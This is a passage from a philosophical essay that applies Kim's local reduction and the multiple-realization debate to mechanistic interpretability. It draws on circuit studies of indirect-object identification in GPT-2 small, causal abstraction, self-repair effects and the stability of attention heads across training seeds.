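Geiger and colleagues note that resampling, activation patching and interchange intervention are names for the same operation. Researchers usually call it interchange intervention when they choose the second input to test a hypothesis. For example, if certain heads carry the answer, copying their activity from a sentence where the right answer is "Anna" should make the network answer "Anna". Ablation would show only that the heads matter, whereas a successful interchange also indicates what information they carry.

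Wang and colleagues began at the output and worked backward. Their method, path patching, replaces a head's activity only along chosen routes through the network, which let them separate the head's direct effect on the output from its effect through other heads. They first looked for heads that directly change the gap between the two names' logits, then for heads that influence those heads, and so on.

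The search produced a circuit of 26 heads, out of 144 in the model. At the time, they believed it was the largest attempt to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from beginning to end. They sorted the heads into seven groups:

| Group | Heads | Contribution in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Connect the second "John" with the first |
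| Induction heads | 4 | Make the same connection through the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers away from "John" (S stands for subject) |
| Name movers | 3 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name that the name movers raise |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over if researchers knock out the name movers |

The apparent size of the realizer depends on the experiment. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer. Using 2,048 pairs of prompts, they tried interchange interventions on all 16,384 combinations of the 14 most influential heads. In GPT-2 small, some sets of three heads passed the threshold of 90% success, and no single head or pair in the whole model did. This is consistent with the figure of 26 from Wang and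 colleagues, who wanted the heads that could do the whole task with the others switched off. In the interchanges, the rest of the network keeps working, so a few heads near the end may be enough to change the answer.

Besides the 26 heads, the realizer must include some of the neurons in the blocks between the attention layers. Wang and colleagues left these blocks running when they studied the heads. When they removed every such block after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. The experiments did not determine what these neurons do.

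### Testing a circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests. The first is **faithfulness**, which requires the circuit to perform about as well as the full model. They mean-ablated all heads outside the circuit and measured the average gap between the two names' logits. The gap fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

A circuit can be faithful and still leave out much of the mechanism. If a model has two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer, a researcher who found only one would get a perfect faithfulness score. The **completeness** test is meant to catch such omissions by requiring the circuit and the full model to behave similarly even after researchers remove the same components from both. In this example, removing the known circuit's components would leave nothing of that circuit, but the full model would still produce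 the answer through the second one.

There are too many sets of components to try them all, so Wang and colleagues tried random sets and whole groups of heads, and the circuit did well on both. They then ran a search that picked heads one at a time to make the circuit and the model differ as much as possible. Removing the sets it found caused differences of up to 3.09, almost as large as the full model's original gap, so the circuit is incomplete. These sets mixed heads from several groups in a way the researchers could not interpret.

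The third test, **minimality**, checks that the circuit has no unnecessary parts. A head passes if removing it makes a clear difference once at least one set of other heads has been removed. Every head in the circuit passed, although some changed the gap by only about 1% of its original size.

Later work has cast some doubt on the faithfulness score. Zhang and colleagues tested the same circuit on a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 matches an empty circuit. It scored 0.956 with mean ablation, 0.906 with optimal ablation and 0.644 with resampling. The circuit and the model were the same each time, so the score depends partly on the choice of replacement values. It also depends on the prompts. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), an automated method found a circuit in GPT-2 using sentences with two people. The circuit scored 0.07 on such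 sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three. Because it scored so low even on sentences with two people, this comparison is weak evidence about how well a good circuit would work on other prompts.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the circuit makes the same mistakes as GPT-2 small. With mean ablation, the circuit agreed with the model on more than 99% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those the model got wrong. There were only two names to choose from, so the circuit chose the right name on the rest and did the task better than the model.

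The researchers recovered most of the missing errors by restoring some of the heads that the circuit had left out, at 63 combinations of head and position. On 26,000 new sentences, 225 of which the model got wrong, the share of errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its agreement with the model on the other sentences fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions with a similar structure raised the share to at most 41.3%. Many of the newly reproduced errors depended on the object in the sentence. When the researchers replaced the information that the added heads took from the object's position with the information for "snack", 107 of these 137 errors disappeared.

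The role of the capability is defined only by correct answers, so its realizer doesn't have to explain mistakes. But the mistakes come largely from the same heads as the correct answers. In 120 of the 137 cases, Zhang and colleagues could make the original circuit give the wrong name just by changing what its name movers received from the S-inhibition heads. The circuit of 26 heads is a simplified version of a mechanism in GPT-2 small that usually produces the right name and sometimes, for traceable reasons, the wrong one. For a reduction in Kim's sense, the simplification is acceptable as an explanation of why the model usually succeeds, but it would be a mistake to identify the capability with exactly those 26 heads.

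### Step three: explaining how the circuit fills the role

Kim's third step is to explain how the parts produce the effects in the definition, which here depends on how attention heads work. For each position in the text, a head computes two lists of numbers, called a query and a key. It compares the position's query with the keys of that position and all earlier ones. The better a key matches the query, the more information the head takes from that key's position. Researchers call this "attending" to the position.

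In the example, the process begins at the second "John", where the duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before and in what position. The induction heads get the same information indirectly. The previous-token heads have already copied information about the first "John" to the next word, "went", and the induction heads attend from the second "John" to "went".

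At the last word, "to", the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and pick up this information. They pass it to the queries of the name movers, which then attend less to "John" and more to "Mary". The name movers copy the name they attend to, which raises the logit of "Mary". The negative name movers lower that logit. Wang and colleagues speculate that this keeps the model from being too confident, since training heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

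The circuit therefore finds the names, rules out the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left.

Wang and colleagues supported this account with separate experiments on each group. On average, the name movers gave 59% of their attention to the indirect object. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

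They also found that the S-inhibition heads send two signals. One carries the name to avoid, and the other carries its position. By copying activity from specially altered sentences, the researchers could reverse either signal and measure the gap between the logits of the right and the wrong name. A simple formula fits the results well:

gap ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

Each signal has the value 1 if correct and −1 if reversed, and the name signal is 0 if it refers to an unrelated name. The position signal therefore has more than twice the influence of the name signal. With both signals reversed, the measured gap was −3.16, which favors "John" almost as strongly as the original gap favored "Mary". Adding text before the sentence made no difference, which suggests that the position signal records the distance between the two occurrences of "John" rather than their positions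 in the text.

These results allow a derivation in Kim's form:

1. In GPT-2 small, sentences from the templates cause the circuit to detect the name that occurs twice, and this causes the network to prefer the other name in 99.3% of cases.
2. By definition, to be able to identify indirect objects is to have some mechanism that such sentences cause to operate and that causes this preference in at least 95% of cases.
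3. Therefore, GPT-2 small can identify indirect objects.

The first premise is empirical and is about this network only. Testers could have reached the conclusion without it, by counting correct answers. The derivation adds an explanation of why the answers are correct, which should help predict behaviour outside the templates. Wang and colleagues used their explanation to make such a prediction. If the model finds "Mary" by ruling out the name that occurs twice, it should have trouble when both names occur twice, so they tried the longer passages in which the error rate rose to 23.4%. In a control passage with an extra "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%. This success is modest because, as they admit, someone could have thought of these passages without knowing the circuit.

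The explanation also has gaps. Wang and colleagues did not find out why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", and they did not check in the weights how the duplicate-token heads recognize a repeated name. Their work therefore meets Endicott's demand for an explanation in terms of parts at the level of heads, but only partly at the level of the weights that make each head do its job.

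### When a network implements an algorithm

It is one thing to describe the circuit as "find the names, rule out the repeated one, output the other", and another to claim that the network really carries out this algorithm. The theory of causal abstraction gives the claim a precise meaning. Geiger and colleagues treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models, that is, as sets of variables in which some determine others. An algorithm H is an abstraction of a network L if, for every intervention i in a suitable set,

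τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω matches each intervention on the network with one on the algorithm. The equation requires that intervening on the network, running it and translating the outcome gives the same result as making the matching intervention on the algorithm and running that. So the algorithm must match the network's behavior under these interventions as well as its normal outputs.

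Geiger and colleagues give the example of a task with two pairs of objects, where the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. A natural algorithm checks whether the first pair matches, checks whether the second does, and then compares the two results. Suppose each object is a number, and a small network has one neuron for max(0, x₁ − x₂) and another for max(0, x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ are the first pair. For the numbers 3 and 5, the neurons have the values 0 and 2. For 4 and 4, both are 0. The algorithm's variable "the first pair matches" therefore corresponds to whether both neurons are 0. If we copy the values of these neurons from a run with a matching first pair into a run with a non-matching one, the final answer should flip, as it does in the algorithm.

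Trained networks are rarely this tidy. In a network that had learned the same task, researchers found no set of neurons that corresponded to the algorithm's variables. They found the variables after rotating the activation space, that is, describing the same activity along new axes that each mix several neurons. Geiger and colleagues call such a redescription a translation and hold that a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is an abstraction of some translation of the system.

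In the indirect-object task, the output of the S-inhibition heads roughly corresponds to the variable "the repeated name". This output carries two signals, one for the name and one for its position. Reversing both is like setting the variable to "Mary", and the network then ranks "John" above "Mary", as the algorithm predicts. But the researchers could also reverse one signal without the other, and the algorithm has no matching intervention because it has only one variable here. The simple algorithm is therefore at best an approximate abstraction of GPT-2 small, and a better one would treat the name and its position separately.

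The definition faces a serious objection if it allows any translation at all. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, researchers can map any network perfectly onto any algorithm if the mapping doesn't have to be linear. (Rotations are linear because they only form weighted sums of activations.) According to Geiger and colleagues, the assumptions are that the network solves the task, that it is large enough for the algorithm to fit, and that each layer preserves roughly all the information from the one before. The experiments in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* also found non-linear mappings that passed more than 80% of interchange tests in untrained networks with random weights.

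For example, in a variation on the task with two pairs, a network might compare the first pair and also compute the final answer directly from all four objects, without comparing the second pair on its own. We can work out what the second comparison would have been from the first comparison and the final answer, so a translation can define a variable for it and make the network look like the original algorithm. But to intervene on the first comparison alone, we would have to rewire the network so that its answer depended only on the second pair. Many people would say this network uses a different method.

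If the objection succeeds, it threatens comparisons between networks as well as the account of one circuit. A network that adds with circles and one that adds with rules of thumb would each count as implementing both methods, and there would be no fact about whether they share a realizer.

Geiger and colleagues are willing to accept that such mappings count as implementation, because each describes a way to control the network through the algorithm's variables. They add that these ways can be too complicated to use, and that researchers have had great difficulty finding them in practice. But they also argue that people usually want an explanation to predict what the system will do with new inputs as well as fit the cases already examined, and a contrived mapping is unlikely to help with that. If a child really solves the task by comparing each pair, we can expect the child to succeed with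 arrows after learning it with faces. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that variables found with linear mappings help predict how language models handle new versions of a task, such as questions that give prices in a different currency.

The second part of the response is stronger. It lets researchers reject contrived mappings by testing a proposed algorithm on inputs that weren't used to find it. It also fits Kim's requirement that a reduction should support predictions about unobserved cases. The original circuit for indirect objects is relatively safe from the objection, since Wang and colleagues exchanged the outputs of whole heads and didn't search through flexible mappings. Researchers who use a learned mapping need more evidence that it isn't contrived. Geiger and colleagues also expect the appropriate restrictions on mappings to differ between kinds of system, such as brains and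 artificial networks. If so, whether two very different systems run the same algorithm will depend partly on which mappings researchers allow for each.

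## Several realizers inside one network

A reduction should be easiest for a single network, because nobody has to show that other networks work the same way. But it still assumes that the network has only one realizer for the capability. GPT-2 small gives reason to doubt this, since its circuit for identifying indirect objects includes eight heads that take over when researchers knock out three others.

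### Variation within one brain

Kim allowed for this possibility. With two mechanisms, P₁ and P₂, for a mental state M, the bridge law for structure type S becomes:

S → (M ↔ (P₁ or P₂))

This is still a necessary and sufficient condition, so it can serve in a local reduction. But Kim also argued that a disjunction of very different properties doesn't support generalizations. If P₁ and P₂ have little in common, what we learn about M from cases of P₁ gives us no reason to expect the same in cases of P₂. The problem that local reduction was supposed to solve then arises within a single system.

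The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three philosophers who raised this point against reduction. Ned Block argued in 1978 that if we define mental states narrowly enough for each to match one neural state, psychology will lose most of its generalizations. In 1993, Ronald Endicott cited evidence from neuroscience that different neural structures can come to serve the same function in one person after an injury, during development or when a task changes. The same year, Terence Horgan suggested that a mental state might have many neural realizers even in one person at one moment, which he presented as a possibility nobody could yet rule out.

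Kim can handle Endicott's cases by tying structure types to a time. A brain before an injury and the same brain afterward can belong to different structure types, each with its own realizer. This doesn't help with Horgan's case, which involves only one structure. Trained networks are closer to Horgan's case, since their weights normally stay fixed. If such a network has two realizers for a capability, it has both at the same time.

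### Three ways to end up with two candidates

A trained network doesn't gain and lose its capabilities from one prompt to the next, so for a single network it helps to read "M if and only if P" as a claim about occasions. The network exercises the capability on a prompt if and only if P operates. Now suppose that experiments pick out two sets of components, P₁ and P₂, and each seems to be the realizer. This could mean several things:

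- **Both sets are active, and either is enough.** The condition is then "P₁ or P₂". This is multiple realization if the two sets work in different ways. If they are copies of one mechanism, it is only redundancy, much as having two kidneys doesn't give a person two ways of filtering blood.
- **P₂ is a spare that acts only after damage to P₁.** "M if and only if P₁" is true on every normal occasion, but it's false that the network would fail without P₁. Whether P₂ belongs in the condition depends on whether the damaged network still counts as the same structure type.
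- **P₁ and P₂ are two descriptions of one mechanism.** The capability has one realizer, so this isn't multiple realization. The condition holds, but we don't know which description to use in explaining how P fills the role.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to test how parts of a circuit combine. A component may need all of its inputs (AND), need any one of them (OR), or add their effects together (ADDER). If researchers disrupt one input to an OR, the answer doesn't change because the other input is enough. A search that works by disruption therefore tends to find only part of an OR, or to miss it. If researchers instead start with everything disrupted and restore one input to the OR, the answer comes back. With an AND, disrupting one input changes the answer, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back. With an ADDER, both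 experiments have a partial effect. An ADDER is one realizer with many contributors, but it is easy to mistake for several realizers.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers in GPT-2 small at once, but the gap between the two names' logits fell by only 5%. They then selected the eight heads that now had the strongest direct effect on the output. Before the knockout, four of these had behaved much like name movers. The others had done different things, such as copying both names equally or copying the subject of the sentence.

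Wang and colleagues suspected that this resulted from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any of them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. For middle layers, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the lost support for the model's answer.

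Much of this compensation doesn't come from a second mechanism, so it doesn't show that neural computations in general are multiply realizable. McGrath and colleagues found that a later attention layer sometimes contributes more after a knockout, which does look like a second mechanism. But they also found that some late blocks of neurons, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lower it less when an earlier layer stops supporting that answer, and this compensates for the loss without anything new producing the answer.

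Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, knocked out single heads in several families of models, using ordinary text from the training data. The compensation was generally incomplete, but it varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded what was lost. Perhaps 30% of it came from normalization, which rescales the running list of numbers before the model computes its output. Removing a head's contribution tends to make these numbers smaller, so the rescaling amplifies whatever remains, without any other component taking over the head's job.

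Some compensation may be part of normal operation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five of seven model families, layers partly reverse what the layer just before them added, and reverse larger additions more strongly. If researchers knock out a layer in such a model, the next layer has less to reverse, which could look like repair. But GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, so the pattern can't explain its backup name movers.

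The backup name movers are therefore the clearest example of a spare, and their effect on the biconditional depends on how we define the structure type. Knocking out a head doesn't change the weights, so by Harding and Sharadin's criterion the network is still the same model, and the condition for copying the right name is "the name movers or the backups". If the structure type covers only the undamaged network, the condition is just "the name movers". This simpler condition explains why the model succeeds in ordinary use, but an engineer who wanted to stop GPT-2 small from copying names would need the one that includes the backups.

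### Rival circuits in GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, argue that an undamaged network can have several realizers. They searched GPT-2 for small sets of connections that could identify indirect objects with every other connection set to zero. After finding one set, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two sets, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both chose the right name every time but shared only 96 connections. Over 20 searches, the sets averaged more than 99% accuracy, but only 11 connections appeared in all of them.

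Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has many mechanisms for this task and that all of them are active in normal operation. If so, the realizer would be a disjunction of those mechanisms. But the experiment shows only that each set of connections is enough when it runs alone. When they removed only the first set, which left nearly all of the second in place, accuracy fell to 46%, no better than guessing between two names. The 96 connections that the sets share may have been essential, or connections outside both sets may have interfered. In either case, the second set couldn't do the task inside GPT-2 without the first, so the two are not independent realizers.

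Their mathematical explanation also fits a single, widely distributed mechanism. The model's output is roughly a sum of many contributions, and these have so many possible subsets that different ones will give almost the same total.

The smallest set they found has three connections and chooses the right name 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input through the first block of neurons to one attention head, and from there to the output. Wang and colleagues had classed this head as a negative name mover because it lowers the score of "Mary" in the full model. In isolation, the head receives the information it copies but not the information that directs its attention, so it probably attends to all the names alike. It would then lower the score of "John" more than that of "Mary", because "John" occurs twice. If this is right, the isolated circuit solves the task in a way that the full model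 doesn't, and its success is weak evidence about what realizes the capability in GPT-2.

The number of rival circuits also depends on what researchers require of them. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues found that the least similar pair of circuits shared 6.4% of their connections when circuits only had to choose the right name, and 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for all tokens. We would expect this if a more detailed role has fewer realizers.

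### Every subset of twelve neurons

Researchers often support a claim about a group of neurons by changing the whole group and showing that the model's answer changes. For example, the company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from the language model Qwen3-32B, and the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* changed from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons had little effect. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examined how much of such a group is necessary. It used smaller models and groups of 12 neurons, so every one of a group's 4,096 subsets could be tested.

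One of the two studies gives a reason for caution about what counts as a realizer. In it, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons made almost no difference. The effect also appeared on rephrased questions and on ten new ones. By the usual standards, the selected neurons look like part of the mechanism for recalling capitals.

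Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with those from other questions about capitals, and the model's preference barely changed. The neurons had been almost equally active on every question, so nothing suggested that they carried information about any particular city. They may be more like a calculator's battery, which every sum depends on but which doesn't do the adding. An experiment that only switches components off can't distinguish the realizer of a capability from the conditions the realizer needs to work.

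The other study used questions that require two facts, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer "Scar", a model has to work out that the main character is Simba. Yavuz ran a simpler question, which asks only for the main character, and copied the activations of 12 selected neurons from that run into the run with the full question. If the model then preferred "Simba" to "Scar", the answer had flipped. Yavuz repeated this with other chains of two facts, using only those that the model could answer correctly:

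| Model | Chains tested | Answer flips with all 12 neurons | Flipped chains in which two non-overlapping subsets each flip the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 7 of 8 |

Random groups of 12 neurons never flipped an answer. The full group was rarely necessary, and in some chains a single neuron was enough. In the *Lion King* chain, the smallest subset that worked had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma.

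These results show that changing either set of neurons is enough to change the answer. That doesn't mean each set realizes the ability separately, because neither may be able to produce the right answer alone. If either set could produce "Scar" without the other, disrupting only one shouldn't have changed the answer. This argument isn't conclusive, because the copied activations also push the model towards "Simba" and might overpower an intact mechanism.

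Adding up the neurons' individual effects accounts for 84–90% of the variation between subsets. This looks like an ADDER. Suppose eight people are pushing a car and any four of them could move it. There are many ways to split them into two groups that could each move the car, but every group would use the same method. On a steeper slope, it might take more than half of the people, and any two successful groups would overlap.

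Yavuz found a similar pattern. Non-overlapping subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only weakly favored the right answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where it favored that answer more strongly. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data, so the pattern needs to be tested on new data. If it appears there too, the number of apparent realizers depends partly on how close the model was to giving a different answer.

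### Many descriptions of one mechanism

Yavuz tested every subset of a chosen group, but the choice of group could still affect the result. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks so small that they could search nearly the whole space of explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler operations in several ways, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

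They first ran every possible circuit in this network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they listed the simpler operations that its neurons could be carrying out, given their activations. They found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that matched the intermediate steps. Both algorithms passed every interchange intervention, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network.

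As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions.

The interpretations of a given circuit all concern the same neurons with the same activations. They differ in which activations count as "true" and which as "false", and therefore in which operation each neuron seems to carry out. The 85 circuits differ in their parts, but the list can include both a circuit and a larger one that contains it. These figures therefore don't mean that a network with a handful of neurons has thousands of realizers for XOR.

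The biconditional therefore still holds if P is the network's actual pattern of weights and activations. The difficulty is in Kim's third step, where the rival algorithms give different accounts of how P produces the right output. In a language model, researchers could try to choose between rival algorithms by testing new inputs, but XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from any noise researchers add, so there is little left to test. Méloux and colleagues suggest that we may not need a unique explanation if the ones we have let us predict and control the network. That may be enough for engineering, but it doesn't settle which algorithm, if any, the network uses.

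Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied a task in which a language model sees a sequence of tokens, then sees its beginning again and has to continue it. They varied how common the tokens were in the training data and extracted 75 circuits from five models. The circuits for common and rare tokens had different connections, but so did circuits from repeated searches with the same kind of tokens. Connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa, so the differences don't by themselves show that the mechanisms differ. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most circuits were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

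Finding no difference is informative only if the test could have detected one. To check this, Makou and colleagues trained small networks to either copy a token from the prompt or recall a memorized answer, depending on a cue. In six of these networks, they confirmed by ablation that the two rules relied on different components, and their method correctly detected two mechanisms. It could still have missed differences inside a single component, or very small differences in performance.

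Whether two circuits look alike also depends on the size of their parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components are similar across examples of the same task, but also across unrelated tasks, because they contain largely the same blocks of neurons. Circuits made of single neurons differ between tasks and even between examples of the same task. A researcher could therefore find one realizer or many in the same network, depending on the level of detail they choose.

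### Different mechanisms for different prompts

The best evidence for several realizers in one network comes from circuits that fail on another version of the same task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compared 136 pairs of task versions across three models. The versions differed in, for example, grammar or the number of people in the sentence. In 43 pairs, each circuit also worked on the other version. In 86 pairs, only one did, which could mean that one mechanism includes the other. In the remaining seven pairs, neither circuit worked on the other version. Four of these pairs involved indirect objects, and three involved remembering which object is in which box.

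This evidence isn't conclusive, because each circuit contained only the top 5% of the model's connections and may have left out something both versions need. But it is stronger than a difference in connections alone, since the circuits also behave differently.

A single circuit with a high score doesn't rule out two mechanisms either. When the researchers mixed addition problems with questions about boxes, they got one circuit for Llama-3.1-8B that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, where 1 matches the full model. A circuit found with addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, so the circuit from the mixed problems had evidently combined two mechanisms.

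If the seven failures reflect different mechanisms, they are close to what Horgan had in mind. The network's structure stays the same, but its realizer for one capability changes from one prompt to the next. "M if and only if P₁" is then false for the task as a whole, and "M if and only if P₁ or P₂" is true. Researchers could avoid the disjunction by dividing the capability, for example into identifying indirect objects among two people and among three. Each part might then have a single realizer. But Block's objection applies to this solution. If researchers keep dividing capabilities until each one matches a single mechanism, the resulting capabilities may be too narrow to support the generalizations that made the original one worth studying.

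## How far a realizer is shared between networks

Kim's local reductions need structure types whose members share a realizer, and he usually used species as examples. One objection is that even a species is too broad a type, because human brains differ from one another and each brain changes as it matures or after an injury. Kim accepted that this may well be true and gave two replies.

Kim noted that neuroscientists look for explanations that hold for all or most normal members of a species, so they evidently don't expect huge differences between individuals. He thought they probably had good reason for this. He also argued that individual differences don't affect the metaphysics. Even if everyone's pain had a different physical basis, each person would still belong to some structure type, perhaps as its only member, and their psychology would be reducible to their own neurobiology. But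 research on such narrow types might no longer be worth doing. Kim concluded that a science of human psychology is possible only because of the "fortunate fact" that people are physically similar enough, though he suspected they are less alike than cars of the same Chevrolet model.

Kim's second reply applies easily to neural networks, since each network's weights and calculations determine its outputs. Whether the first also applies is an empirical question. A detailed account of GPT-2 small is much more valuable if it also applies to other networks. AI researchers can investigate this more directly than neuroscientists can, because they can retrain a network and change one thing at a time.

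### Networks that differ only in their seed

The narrowest class with more than one member contains networks with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. To compare such networks, He and colleagues defined the size of a circuit. For any set of components S, let μ(S) be the share of interchange interventions on S that succeed, meaning that the network gives the answer that the second input calls for. The circuit size at a threshold τ is the size of the smallest set that succeeds more often than τ:

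M(τ) = min { |S| : μ(S) > τ }

They first calculated this for 30 recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time and keep a memory in hidden units. Each network had six hidden units and learned to output whether the digits so far in a six-digit binary sequence included an odd or even number of 1s. In a typical intervention, a network reads 100 in one run and 110 in another. The researchers set some of the hidden units in the first run to their values from the second, then feed in three more digits. The intervention succeeds if the final answer is right for a sequence that began with 110.

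The networks had so few units and inputs that He and colleagues could calculate the success rate of every set exactly. All 30 networks did the task perfectly. At a threshold of 0.9, the circuit size was two units in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in one.

They then applied the same measure to indirect object identification in GPT-2 small and five other language models with the same architecture. Researchers at Stanford had trained those five with a single recipe and different seeds. The table gives the success rate of the best sets of heads in each model:

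| Model | Task accuracy | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Size at 0.9 | Size at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |

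The sizes at 0.9 cover all 144 heads of each model, but the figure of four for GPT-2 small at 0.95 covers only its 14 most influential heads. The difference between GPT-2 small and the other five models may not be due to the seed, because OpenAI trained GPT-2 small separately and the Stanford models scale their attention scores differently. Comparing the five Stanford models with each other is a cleaner test of the seed's effect. All five need two heads at a threshold of 0.9, but two of them need three at 0.95.

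### What a difference in circuit size means

Success rates vary continuously, so the size of a network's circuit depends on where we set the threshold, even though the network itself stays the same. In the models with seeds 49 and 343, the best pair of heads only just passes 90%. If we raised the threshold to 91%, both models would need three heads and GPT-2 small would need four. If we lowered it to 45%, GPT-2 small would need two and the model with seed 81 only one.

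The success rates are more informative. The best pair succeeds less than half the time in GPT-2 small but more than 90% of the time in the other five models, so the networks differ substantially in how they spread information over their heads.

A difference in the number of heads doesn't prove that two networks use different algorithms, since one network may split a signal among three heads that another carries with two. The three heads in GPT-2 small all belong to the S-inhibition group, which reduces the name movers' attention to the repeated name, so they contribute to the same step. Equal numbers of heads wouldn't prove that two networks use the same algorithm either, since a pair of heads in one network could do a different job from a pair in another.

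The interventions also changed the heads' outputs only at the last word, so we can learn little from them about how each network detected the repeated name earlier in the sentence. The heads' positions suggest some similarity. In each Stanford model, only one of the 10,296 possible pairs passes the 0.9 threshold, and that pair always has one head in layer 8 and the other in layer 9 or 10.

### Comparing attention heads across retrained models

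Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared heads without choosing a task. They trained 26 kinds of small GPT-like models, with 7 million to 124 million parameters. They trained each kind with up to eight layers 50 times, and each 12-layer kind five times, using a new seed each time. For every head in one network, they recorded how strongly it attended from each token to the others on a set of prompts. They found the most similar head in the same layer of each retrained network. A head's stability is the average similarity of these best matches, where 1 means the attention patterns are identical.

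Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In one eight-layer model, average stability fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. The dip was deeper in models with more layers and on longer prompts. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was usually 40–80% of the way through. The S-inhibition heads of GPT-2 small are in this range, so they may be among the harder parts of their circuit to find again in a retrained model.

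Bali and colleagues conclude that circuits are less universal than similar performance might suggest. Their measure is strict because it matches each head with only one head in another network. If two heads in one network divide the work of one head in another, all three heads may score low even though the networks use the same method. The measure also records where a head attends, but not what it copies from there.

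The running total to which all heads add their outputs was consistently more stable across seeds than the heads themselves, so different heads can produce similar totals. Some of the variation between seeds is avoidable. When Bali and colleagues replaced the optimizer Adam with AdamW, which keeps weights from growing too large, heads in the deeper models became much more stable, while the models' ability to predict text barely changed.

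*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports a similar result for heads that attend to the previous token. These heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, with little difference between seeds or even between models. But their positions varied between seeds, and varied more between models, so researchers couldn't use a head's position in one network to find the same kind of head in another.

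### One network at different stages of training

Kim defined structure types relative to a time, so a network may belong to different types before and after further training. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this matters in Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved 154 snapshots of each model during training.

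Individual heads changed function during training. In the model with 160 million parameters, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. Another head, which helped the model continue sequences such as the days of the week, lost this function late in training just as a head in a later layer took it over. The model's performance on the tasks stayed roughly the same.

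To find out whether the algorithm had changed, Tigges and colleagues identified the circuit for indirect objects at the end of training and divided it into three steps. For each step, they measured the effect of disrupting the heads that were supposed to carry it out, as a share of the effect of disrupting everything that could have influenced that step. This share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that directly affect the output. It did not shift dramatically when individual heads changed functions.

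If particular heads define a structure type, the network changed type during training while keeping its capability, but if kinds of heads and the connections between them define it, the network stayed in one type after the circuit formed. The evidence for the second description is good but incomplete, because Tigges and colleagues designed their measures to recognize a known algorithm, and a result of 50% leaves room for another mechanism to contribute.

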